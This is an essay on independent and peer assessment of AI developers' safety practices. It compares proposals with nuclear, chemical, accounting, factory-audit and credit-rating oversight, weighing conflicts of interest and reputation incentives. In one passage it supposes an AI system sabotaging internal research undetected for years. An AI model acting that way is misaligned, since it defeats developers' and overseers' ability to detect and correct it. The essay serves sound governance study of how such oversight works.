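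The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over these years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, the programme protected its members from some criticism and exposed outsiders to more. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study covers only toxic emissions, so it can't rule out that members improved in other ways, such as preparing for emergencies.

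By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security programme with mandatory third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required members to obtain third-party certification.

Two studies found that certification had no detectable effect on average, which suggests that the lack of an outside check was not the main problem. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared members' plants with other plants before and after certification was introduced, adjusting for the fact that companies chose whether to join, and found no average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification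 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. The average effect was again statistically insignificant.

Certification may still have had an effect that was too small or too uneven to detect, but these results should worry anyone who thinks an outside assessor is enough to repair a weak programme. One possible explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without showing that the system reduces pollution. In the terms used for safety frameworks, the company could pass a compliance review without anyone doing an adequacy review.

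### When peers are strict

INPO and early Responsible Care each began after a disaster that hurt its whole industry, and executives from member companies governed both. They differed in at least four ways that should affect how strict peers are.

| Condition | Nuclear companies in INPO | Chemical companies in early Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Shared losses | An accident threatens every plant, and companies share some of the cost | An accident damages the whole industry's reputation |
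| Real sanctions | Higher insurance costs, pressure from other chief executives, suspension | Expulsion, which the association never used |
| Similar plants | Existing plants use the same broad type of reactor | Products range from industrial gases to man-made fibres |
| A regulator that steps in | The NRC can inspect a plant and shut it down | No regulator enforced the codes |

Two cases can't show which of these matters most, especially since the industries differ in other ways. King and Lenox add that nuclear power had fewer companies and that government regulation had limited competition between them. They suspect that sanctions matter most, and that informed outsiders have to administer them. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King similarly argues that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial checks and on either pressure from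 campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

AI developers would share some of the losses from a disaster. If terrorists used one company's model to make a biological weapon, governments would probably restrict all the companies that build similar models, so each developer has a reason to care about its competitors' safeguards. But a smaller failure could help competitors, because customers who stopped trusting one company's chatbot could switch to another within minutes. Lenox (2004) warns in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* about free riding, where a company benefits from others' efforts without contributing. A developer could free ride by letting its competitors pay for careful reviews while it spent its own money on a better model.

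The law also requires nuclear companies to share losses from major accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage exceeds the responsible company's own insurance, the owners of other reactors must contribute "retrospective premiums", which they pay after the accident. A nuclear executive who overlooks danger at another company's plant may therefore see their own company help pay for an accident there. AI developers have no comparable arrangement.

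Sanctions would be difficult too. An AI consortium could expel a member that broke its own safety framework, but the company could go on selling its models. It might even leave before the consortium announced anything. Harsher penalties could conflict with competition law, which King and Lenox identify as one reason the chemical association had so little power over its members. If four AI companies agreed to make a fifth delay a new model, a court would have good reason to suspect them of protecting their own sales, even if they meant to protect the public. Insurance would avoid some of these problems, since an insurer could charge a careless developer more without any competitor having a say. But this would work only if developers needed the insurance and the insurer saw the reviews.

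AI developers' main advantage as reviewers of one another is that they train broadly similar models and worry about many of the same dangers. A researcher who tests models for one company could quickly understand how another does it. Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives little help with biological weapons, but its testers gave the model only one attempt at each task. An accountant would probably miss the problem, while a reviewer from another developer might notice it and know from experience that the model's score would rise sharply with ten attempts.

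The same knowledge makes the reviewer a commercial risk to the company. To check the test properly, she would need to see an unreleased model, its results and perhaps the methods the company uses to get the most out of it. She would then return to a competitor that could use all of this. Even if she kept every promise of confidentiality, she couldn't forget that a particular method had worked. INPO can keep data about electricity markets out of its reviews because inspectors don't need it to judge whether a pump is safe, but the information needed to judge an AI model's safety is often commercially valuable.

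A consortium could reduce the problem by employing permanent reviewers, as INPO does, and borrowing developers' staff only for narrow questions. The more it relied on permanent reviewers, the less the arrangement would be peer review. It could hire developers' former staff full time, but their knowledge would slowly go out of date in a field that changes every few months. INPO's experience with start-up reactor companies isn't encouraging either, and AI developers' rivalry and secrecy make them more like those companies than like the established utilities that founded INPO.

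Finally, an AI consortium would need a government behind it. No US agency licenses advanced AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors, so a developer could reject its peers' findings without fearing that an agency would shut its model down. The European Commission is a more plausible backstop because the EU's AI Act gives it powers over developers that sell models in Europe, including the power to fine them. But the Commission could act only if it learned about the problem. INPO's policy is to make sure the NRC hears about violations, and an AI consortium that shared its findings only with its members would lose much of the benefit of having a regulator.

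Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about consortia in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They studied safety initiatives in nuclear power and aviation, and argue that similar ones could play an important part in AI by drawing on the companies' expertise and resources. Their view is compatible with doubts about peer review, because a consortium can share useful knowledge without being able to discipline anyone. Two of their seven recommendations are addressed to national regulators, so they don't rely on the companies alone.

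### What AI developers do now

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to INPO in the AI industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and its member companies fund it. Much of its published work concerns safety frameworks. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* describes plans to develop best practices, standard ways of testing models and methods for checking whether safeguards work. It lists publications on topics such as how to set thresholds, but no review of any member's framework.

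This makes the forum more like a standards body than an inspector. INPO also writes standards and shares lessons, but it then sends people to check whether plants meet the standards. Without such inspections, a developer can ignore even good advice that it helped write.

The forum's August 2025 report gives three purposes for third-party assessments. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own work. Assessors might repeat a test, ask whether it measures the right thing, or examine whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion that a model is safe. "Robustness" means examining the same safety claims with different methods, which the assessors may choose themselves, or trying to break through a model's safeguards as an attacker would. "Supplementation" means giving the developer expertise or capacity that it lacks.

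Confirmation comes closest to reviewing a framework. An assessor could check whether a developer's tests met its internal requirements, which is part of a compliance review. An assessor could also challenge the reasoning behind a decision to release a model, which is closer to an adequacy review. The Frontier Model Forum gives useful examples of flaws to look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

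In supplementation, outside experts do part of the developer's own work, so it isn't a check on the developer. Biologists hired to design a company's test for biological weapons, for example, may make the test much better. But counting their work as a third-party assessment could mislead outsiders into thinking someone has checked the company.

The forum says that assessments where the assessor chooses the methods can also involve people inside the company who are "sufficiently independent" of the teams that test the model and build its safeguards. It doesn't explain how to decide what is sufficient, such as whether the assessors could just report to a different manager or would need to report directly to the board. Either way, the company would still employ them, as it does an internal audit team, so their approval shouldn't count as an outside assessment. An industry consortium has an obvious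 interest in a definition that its members can satisfy with their own staff.

Developers have come closer to peer review without the forum. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models that the other had already released, and published the results. This showed that direct competitors can examine each other's products and report unwelcome findings. But they avoided the hardest problem, which is letting a competitor study an unreleased model or read internal records. They also didn't assess whether either company had followed its safety framework.

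A formal consortium review could check that too, but the forum's report doesn't propose that members inspect one another. It calls instead for accreditation frameworks to identify qualified assessors, along with shared methods, secure access for assessors, and sustainable funding for their work.

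## Shared membership, careers and shareholdings

If AI developers inspected one another, every assessor would belong to the same group as the company it assessed. Critics of peer review argue that this weakens judgement even when nobody intends to be dishonest. US audit firms are a good test of this claim, because they reviewed one another for about 25 years, until the collapse of the energy company Enron discredited the arrangement. Their experience is also relevant to AI assessors outside any consortium, who may have worked for developers, own shares in them or have friends there.

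### The argument from shared membership

Reviewers in a consortium know that their own company will be reviewed too. An engineer who finds that another developer tested its model for biological weapons risks too late may call it a minor lapse, hoping for similar leniency next year. The consortium could bar companies from reviewing each other in pairs, but that only partly solves the problem when there are few members. If company A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, no two companies trade reviews, yet all three still benefit if everyone is lenient. This arrangement is fragile, though, because C can be strict with A without fearing A's next review.

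Members also fund the consortium and sit on its board. If its staff want to suspend a member or publish a damning report, they need the support of companies that could later face the same treatment. The usual remedy is to appoint outsiders to the board and guarantee the consortium's budget, which works only if members can't take the money back.

A developer that reviews a competitor may also be hurt by its own harsh findings. If it announces that the competitor's safeguards don't work, customers and legislators may conclude that nobody's do, much as the Bhopal accident damaged careful chemical companies along with careless ones. It may also have to condemn a shortcut that it takes itself. But a fault that reviewers overlook could cause a disaster, which would hurt the industry far more than a bad report, and the reviewer may win the customers that the criticised company loses.

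Defenders of peer review also argue that peers know where to look for faults, because they have faced the same deadlines and temptations. That knowledge helps the public only if reviewers report what they find. Researchers have studied whether rivalry makes reviewers in accounting do so.

### How audit firms reviewed one another

After several corporate frauds in the 1970s, congressional investigators called for government inspections of audit firms. The profession's US association, the AICPA, responded in 1977 with a voluntary peer review programme (Löhlein, 2016, *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*). From 1989, firms that audited listed companies had to take part.

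Each firm had a review every three years. The reviewers asked whether the firm had a well-designed system for controlling the quality of its audits and whether it followed that system. These questions roughly correspond to an adequacy review and a compliance review. The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of the files. The firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, go through an association of accounting firms, or pick another firm to do the review.

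Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, one for each firm. In 914 of them, the firm had picked another firm as its reviewer. The AICPA prohibited two firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no violations. They also counted the listed companies each firm gained or lost as clients in the year after its review.

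| Reviewer's opinion | Number of firms | Share of firms | Average net change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | 45.3% | +3.5% |
| Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | 50.6% | −0.3% |
| Serious weaknesses ("modified") or very serious ones ("adverse") | 41 | 4.1% | −6.8% |

Seven of the reviews, or 0.7%, were adverse. The low rate could mean that reviewers were lenient or that most firms were good. But reviewers reported at least one significant weakness in more than half of the firms, which makes it unlikely that they routinely covered for one another.

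The opinions also seem to have given clients new information. Firms with bad reviews hadn't been losing clients in the year before the reviews, and their later losses were linked to weaknesses that clients couldn't have seen. Firms with clean reviews were less likely to have audited a company that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, accused of publishing misleading accounts.

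The most useful result for AI is that reviewers gave worse opinions to firms they competed with. Hilary and Lennox defined competitors as firms located nearby or, for the largest, firms that also operated nationally. The faults were probably real rather than exaggerated to win business, since Hilary and Lennox read the letters in which firms responded to their reviews and found none that disputed the findings.

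This supports the claim that rivals have reasons to be harsh, but it also shows a weakness in the system, since a firm could avoid a harsh review by picking a reviewer that didn't compete with it. Teams appointed by the AICPA also gave worse opinions, though there were only 14 of them. Firms that reviewed others received better opinions than firms that didn't, but the data can't show whether they were better firms or whether fellow reviewers went easy on them.

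Most of the firms in the study were small, with a median of 25 staff. The record for the largest firms looks worse. According to CMA Australia's *KPMG Caught Out by US Watchdog*, a US Senate committee found that peer review had produced no adverse or qualified reports on a major accounting firm in 25 years. Ernst & Young did give a modified report to McGladrey & Pullen, a national firm outside the "Big Five", in the 2001–2002 review year. CNN (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that SEC staff had found what they considered major mistakes in peer reviews of Big Five firms, and that the final assessments often ignored them.

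An AI consortium would probably resemble the Big Five more than the hundreds of small firms. It would have a few large members, all well known to one another, and a bad report on any of them would be national news.

### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

In autumn 2001, Deloitte & Touche was about to finish its review of Arthur Andersen, another Big Five accounting firm. Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its conclusions, Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients, announced that it would correct its accounts for the previous four years. Enron had paid Andersen about $1 million a week in audit and consulting fees the year before, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). These fees gave Andersen a strong financial reason to keep Enron happy.

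The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) describes how Deloitte extended its review to cover other audits by the Houston office responsible for Enron, and Andersen's handling of the kinds of transactions that had led to the corrections. But Deloitte didn't examine the Enron audits themselves. Under the profession's standards, peer reviewers normally left out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, and by then Andersen faced lawsuits over Enron.

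In January 2002 Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte. Deloitte had reviewed 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's documentation and its communication with clients' audit committees, as Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported, but its overall opinion was clean. The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 20441* (2008) announced a settlement with the accountant who had issued Andersen's opinions on Enron. According to the SEC, the opinions for 1998 to 2000 contained material misstatements or omissions about the accounts and the quality of the audits.

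The evidence doesn't show that Deloitte protected Andersen because they belonged to the same profession. The Public Oversight Board, whose members came from outside the firms, was responsible for overseeing peer review. Its staff spent about 700 hours on this review and agreed with the clean opinion. That opinion covered Andersen's system of quality control and gave no assurance about any single audit, which was probably less than many readers assumed.

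Shared membership may have done more damage through the rules for peer review. A committee of the profession set those rules, including one that kept reviewers away from disputed audits. Firms had an interest in that rule because a reviewer's criticism could help the people suing them. After an accident, members of an AI consortium could be similarly tempted to exclude any incident under litigation from review. Even an honest reviewer would then miss the most important evidence.

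### Why Congress ended self-regulation

The Public Oversight Board shows how member firms can weaken a body they fund. The audit firms paid for it through their dues, but it could set its own budget and choose its own members and staff. This formal arrangement was close to the remedy that defenders of consortia propose.

In December 1999 the SEC asked the board to check whether audit firms were obeying independence rules, such as those on owning shares in clients. Soon afterwards, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of varying seriousness. The board began work on reviews of the other large firms. In May 2000 the AICPA section that ran peer review refused to pay for them, and the work stopped.

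The five largest firms then agreed with the SEC that the board would carry out more limited reviews. The board asked the firms for documents in July 2001 but still hadn't received them by mid-January 2002. That month the SEC's chairman proposed a new system of regulation, which he had discussed with the profession but not with the board. Three days later, the board voted to disband. Its members said they could mislead the public by appearing to still oversee the profession.

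By then, peer review had few defenders in Washington. A former SEC chairman told the Senate that the process was "too incestuous", and the board reported that many people summed it up as "you scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". After accounting scandals at Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a new oversight board, independent of the profession, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Audit firms with only private clients stayed in the peer review programme.

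Congress acted in response to the scandals and the loss of trust rather than proof that peer review was useless. The departing board still believed peer review had improved audits. Since 1978, reviewers' findings had led to hundreds of corrective measures, such as hiring an outside consultant to check a firm's work before publication. In December 2001, a disciplinary panel expelled a firm that had failed to take the steps it had promised.

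Löhlein reviewed 47 studies and concluded that both peer review and the later inspections were associated with better audits, though the research left many questions open. Several of the researchers he cites describe the reform as trading expertise for independence. AI developers and governments face a similar choice, but AI expertise is scarcer than accounting expertise, and a larger share of it is inside the companies.

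### Ties between AI assessors and developers

Keeping developers' current staff out of assessments would remove shared membership but leave many looser ties. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, says the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.

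METR has declared several ties to AI companies. It works from a research centre that also hosts some of their staff. Some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. METR also acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. It says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances "required skills and potential bias".

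Such a declaration lets readers judge the risk of bias, but it isn't evidence that METR softened a report. METR's ties didn't prevent it from publicly criticising Anthropic's staff survey, for example, though outsiders can't know whether an assessor without such ties would have criticised more.

Careers can create ties between developers and assessors, whichever way people move. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, and that experience helps him see how a company might avoid scrutiny. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues, or may have left unhappy and judge them too harshly. Someone at an assessor who hopes to join a developer has a reason to be agreeable. If a developer hires someone from an assessor, that person may know which tests the assessor relies on and which questions it tends not to ask.

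Shares give an assessor a more direct interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues propose banning lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but a lead auditor could still own shares in that company's main competitor and profit from a harsh report. A thorough rule would also cover shares in competitors.

An assessor may also have other business with the developer it assesses. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. According to NPR, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, and neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release.

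Gifts, such as those from AI companies' employees to AVERI, are harder to judge. An employee who gives money to AVERI can't withhold an unreleased model from it or cancel a contract, so the developer gains less power from the gift than it would from a fee. But AVERI was still trying to raise another $5.5 million at its launch, according to The Decoder, and an organisation that needs more donations has some reason to avoid upsetting potential donors. Since AVERI campaigns for audits, any such influence would be more likely to affect the rules it proposes than a verdict on a particular model. There is no public evidence that the gifts have had this effect.

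AVERI has also received money from the AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Such donors may favour more auditing, so readers need to know donors' interests as well as their identities.

A donor can connect an assessor to a developer that has never paid it. For example, the founder of a foundation that supports an assessor might own a large stake in a developer. The assessor could truthfully say that the developer doesn't pay for its work, but it might still hesitate to publish a report that would cost the founder a lot of money.

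### What familiarity does to an assessor

The best data on familiarity between auditors and the organisations they audit come from factory audits. Many multinational companies hire auditors to check whether their suppliers employ children, lock fire exits or underpay workers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 such audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory with itself over time, so differences between factories didn't distort the results.

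Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the same factory before. The average audit found 6.5 violations, so this is about 0.3 fewer. The researchers adjusted for whether it was a factory's second, third or later audit, because factories usually improve between audits.

Several traits of the team mattered as well:

| Tie or trait of the audit team | Violations reported |
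|---|---|
| A member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | About 0.14 more per audit |
| All women, compared with all men | About 6% more |
| Men and women, compared with all men | 7% more |

Teams with longer-serving members also reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no detectable difference.

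Short and colleagues couldn't tell why returning auditors reported less. The auditors may have grown friendly with managers, or they may have rechecked the problems they already knew about and missed new ones. The distinction matters for AI because an embedded assessor who has become too friendly with a developer's staff needs replacing, while one who has stopped noticing new problems might only need a new colleague.

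The effect of familiarity is also small compared with the effect of skill. Having a returning auditor on the team reduced the number of violations recorded by about as much as two training courses raised it. Replacing a developer's regular assessor with a newcomer who knows much less about testing models could easily do the public more harm than good. This comparison is only suggestive for AI, because judging a model's biological weapons test takes years of specialised knowledge, while anyone can see a locked fire exit. Skill therefore probably matters more in AI, but familiarity might too, since assessors who rely on judgement have more room to give a developer the benefit of the doubt.

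### Remedies in a small field

Every rule that excludes people with ties to a developer also excludes some of the people who know the most. Suppose 20 people in the world can judge whether a test for biological weapons is hard enough. Eight used to work for the developer, five others own its shares, and three more are married to its employees or are close friends with them. A rule against all these ties leaves four people, who may be too busy or may hope to work for the developer in the future.

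Before it disbanded, the Public Oversight Board proposed a two-year cooling-off period before audit partners could take a job with a company they had audited. Accounting changes slowly enough for that. In AI, two years can cover several generations of models, so a former employee who waits that long before assessing an old employer may return with outdated knowledge. The wait makes more sense for assessors moving to a developer, because an assessor who can't join the developer for a year or two has less reason to please it and can keep using their skills in the meantime.

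Recusal, where someone sits out a particular review, loses less expertise than barring that person from all reviews. A researcher whose husband works at OpenAI can still assess Google. But the assessing organisation needs someone else who can do the review, and small organisations may not have anyone. The recused person should have no say in choosing the replacement or editing the report.

A register of interests discloses assessors' ties without disqualifying anyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and say any departure from the usual safeguards should be justified and prominently disclosed. Friendships and marriages are harder to publish because they involve other people's private lives. An assessor could give the details to an accrediting authority in confidence, and tell the public only that a tie exists and what the assessor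 has done about it. The authority could then check whether assessors with certain ties tend to reach milder conclusions, which someone reading a single report could not do.

Rotating assessors limits how familiar they become with a developer. The Public Oversight Board wanted companies to change auditors every seven years, and California requires companies that report greenhouse gas emissions to change their verifiers every six. There may be too few AI assessors for that, particularly in specialised subjects such as biological weapons. An assessor could more easily rotate its own staff, as Short and colleagues recommend for factory audits. An embedded team could replace half its members at a time, so that the newcomers bring a fresh perspective while the others still know how the developer's systems work.

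The strictest rules should apply to the lead assessor, who writes the conclusions. When the lead has to rely on the technical judgement of a former employee of the developer, a second expert with no ties to the developer should see the same evidence and record any disagreement. Because the field is so small, that expert may well have worked for a competitor. The results from accounting suggest that such a background could make the review stricter, as long as readers know about it.

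## Whether reputation keeps assessors honest

Even an assessor with close ties to a developer might refuse to soften a report, because getting caught could ruin its reputation. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, long used this argument to defend themselves. *Reputation and competition* (Becker and Milbourn, 2009) quotes a claim by Standard & Poor's, one of the largest agencies, that "reputation is more important than revenues", which an investment analyst reported in June 2007. Over the next two years, a great many mortgage investments with top ratings went bad.

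### When leniency pays

The agencies' defence draws on an economic theory about sellers whose customers can't judge quality before they buy. Such a seller will still do good work if the future profits from a good reputation are worth more than the quick gain from doing poor work. For an assessor, leniency pays when the income it protects exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the income lost on exposure.

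In an invented example, an assessor expects $10 million in future fees from a developer that would leave after a harsh report. If the assessor writes a lenient report and someone exposes it, the assessor will lose other clients worth $40 million. The expected loss is $4 million at a 10% chance of exposure and $12 million at 30%. Leniency is therefore profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 25%, where the expected loss equals the $10 million in fees.

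Delay weakens the threat. If exposure would come ten years later and the assessor discounts future losses at 10% a year, the $40 million loss is equivalent to about $15 million today. Even a 30% chance of exposure then means an expected loss of less than $5 million. The people who signed the report may also have retired or changed jobs by then.

Many assessors would write an honest report even if a dishonest one were unlikely to be exposed, but outsiders can't tell which ones. The calculation also applies to assessors that take no fees but depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

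### The chance of exposure in AI

Some mistakes by an assessor are easy to prove. If it reports that a developer switched on a safeguard before release, and the system logs show otherwise, anyone who sees the logs will know the report was wrong. But an assessor that wrongly accepts a weak test for biological weapons can say that experts disagree about such tests. Leniency is therefore safer for the assessor in an adequacy review than in a compliance review, unless the developer's commitments are vague. Homewood and colleagues warn that some commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of conduct, which makes it hard to show that a developer should have failed.

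Outsiders also see too little to catch a lenient assessor. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. A leak, a lawsuit or a whistleblower might reveal this, but an assessor can't know in advance how likely that is.

How soon people discover an assessor's mistake depends on what it judged. If the assessor says that a public chatbot's safeguards are hard to get around, thousands of users can test the claim on the day of release. But a claim that a developer would notice an AI system sabotaging internal research might go untested for years, or for the assessor's whole career.

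After an accident, the public would still have to connect the failure to the assessor. AI systems change so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. An assessor could say that it reviewed an earlier version, and may well be right. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that blame is harder to assign when several firms conduct a review. If an accounting firm leads the review and an evaluation firm checks the tests, each can blame the other for the part that failed.

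Even an assessor widely known to be lenient loses little business if developers like lenient assessors. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that companies typically seek reputable auditors, and the audit firms that Hilary and Lennox studied gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after bad ones. But those companies needed investors to believe their accounts. A developer has a similar reason to hire a strict assessor if it wants to convince an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster. If it only needs a pass to satisfy a contract or law that accepts any assessor, it has reason to choose the most lenient one.

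### The credit-rating agencies

The rating agencies have the same kind of conflict of interest. They grade bonds, which are tradable loans, from AAA (safest) to D (in default). Borrowers pay for the ratings, and investors read them for free. A better rating lets a borrower pay less interest, and some investors, including many pension funds, can hold only bonds above a certain grade. Borrowers therefore want high ratings, whether or not they deserve them.

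Before 2008 the agencies earned more and more from rating complex securities, including those backed by bundles of mortgages. Revenue at Moody's, S&P's main rival, rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models an agency in this position mathematically. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough.

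A good reputation could make a rating agency less honest, because investors who trust the agency will believe its inflated ratings, which gives it more to gain from inflating them. An AI assessor could face the same temptation after years of careful work, especially if one developer began to provide most of its income. In the invented example, the $10 million at stake would grow, while the assessor would have less income from other clients to lose.

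Mathis and colleagues also found that, over the eight years they examined, the three main agencies gave AAA ratings to a growing share of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers). This fits their model but can't show what the agencies' managers were thinking. Cole and Cooley take a more favourable view of reputation. In *Rating Agencies*, they argue that it leads agencies to give sound ratings, although borrowers can still mislead investors by withholding unwelcome ratings.

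A credit rating agency's incentive to protect its reputation may vary with the economy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, say it depends partly on fees, default rates and competition for analysts. In a boom, fees are high and few borrowers default, so agencies have more to gain from leniency and are less likely to be caught. AI assessors also work in a booming industry, and developers can hire away the staff who would notice a weak test.

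The agencies had already survived one public failure. Marandola recounts in *Credit Rating Agencies* that they missed the problems in Enron's accounts and lost credibility when the company collapsed in 2001. Yet in March 2008 an SEC commissioner said that three agencies still had more than 90% of the market. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not survive the scandal. The agencies may have fared better partly because borrowers had few alternatives, particularly since many rules required ratings from officially recognised agencies. Governments that depend on a handful of AI assessors could find it similarly hard to drop one that had failed.

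### What happened when a third agency grew

If customers can't punish a bad agency because they have no alternative, more competition should help, and many policymakers thought it would. Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) tested this idea on ratings of US companies and their bonds from 1995 to 2006. Moody's and S&P had dominated this market until Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded through mergers and acquisitions. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

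Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the first and second halves of the period, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore test whether ratings by Moody's and S&P changed more in industries where Fitch's share grew more, while allowing for lasting differences between industries and for trends that affected all of them.

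One study found that credit ratings became higher and less informative as Fitch's market share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one in five companies, or one in nine after further adjusting for each company's finances. Ratings also became less closely correlated with bonds' market interest rates.

The clearest sign of a problem was that S&P's ratings, the only ones the study used for this test, predicted defaults less well where Fitch's share was high. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. This estimate comes from one version of the analysis, so the direction of the difference matters more than its exact size.

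Becker and Milbourn found that financial ratios from companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch had grown, which suggests that Fitch hadn't simply grown where defaults were hard to predict. Borrowers also couldn't escape a harsh rating by refusing to pay for it, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all public corporate bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting.

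Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government bonds, found mixed results. Ratings by S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another competitor, DBRS, did.

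These studies can't explain why mortgage ratings failed in the 2008 crisis, because they cover corporate and government bonds, which weren't central to it. But Raymond McDaniel, who ran Moody's, had reached a similar view of competition. According to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), he suggested in a 2007 memo that competition might penalise quality. The essay quotes him as writing that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", because borrowers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

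Competition has worked better in some other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that it improved the work of stock analysts, whose forecasts investors can check within months and whose income comes indirectly from those investors. They also cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which improved when a second agency entered the market. AI assessors are more like corporate bond rating agencies than stock analysts, because the company they judge usually pays them and it may take years to learn whether they were right.

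Competition gives an assessor's clients somewhere else to go after a scandal, but it can also leave each assessor with less income to protect. If competition cut the loss in the invented example from $40 million to $20 million, leniency would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below 50%. Supporters of a competitive market in AI verifiers therefore need a way to expose lenient ones.

### When a whole industry shares a reputation

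An industry consortium relies instead on its members' desire to protect the reputation of their whole industry, because the public often can't tell careful companies from careless ones. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) explains that people judge individuals partly by their group when they can't see individual records clearly. For example, after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25%, according to Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*.

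Companies that share a reputation have good reason to prevent one another's accidents. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* quotes INPO's founding chairman calling each nuclear company a "hostage" of every other. But exposing a competitor's fault can also damage the shared reputation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer from one AI developer finds a fault at another. If nobody fixes it, there is a 10% chance of an accident that would lead to new restrictions on all developers and cost the reviewer's company $100 million. Fixing the fault cuts the chance to 1%. Publishing it would force the other developer to act, but would also make customers and legislators distrust the whole industry, which would cost the reviewer's company $5 million.

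| What the reviewer does | Expected loss from an accident | Loss from bad publicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Tells the other developer privately, and it fixes the fault | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Publishes the fault | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |

The reviewer's company does best by warning the other developer privately. Publishing would be better only if the chance that the developer acts on the warning was below about 44%, or if the reviewer's company expected to win more than $5 million of business from its embarrassed competitor.

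In this example, correcting the fault privately makes everyone safer because it cuts the chance of an accident by 90%. But the public hears nothing, just as it would if the reviewer had ignored the fault or never looked for one, so customers and governments can't treat the consortium's silence as evidence that its members are safe.

The chemical industry shows that a shared reputation can recover without clear evidence of better conduct. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after the industry's major crisis, and less after the industry created the Responsible Care programme. But King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made its members cut toxic emissions faster, so it may have reassured people more than it should have.

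Sharing a name also tempts companies to rely on each other's investment in quality. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) shows this long-run effect in a model of two companies, but in the short run the shared name makes each less tempted to exploit a good reputation.

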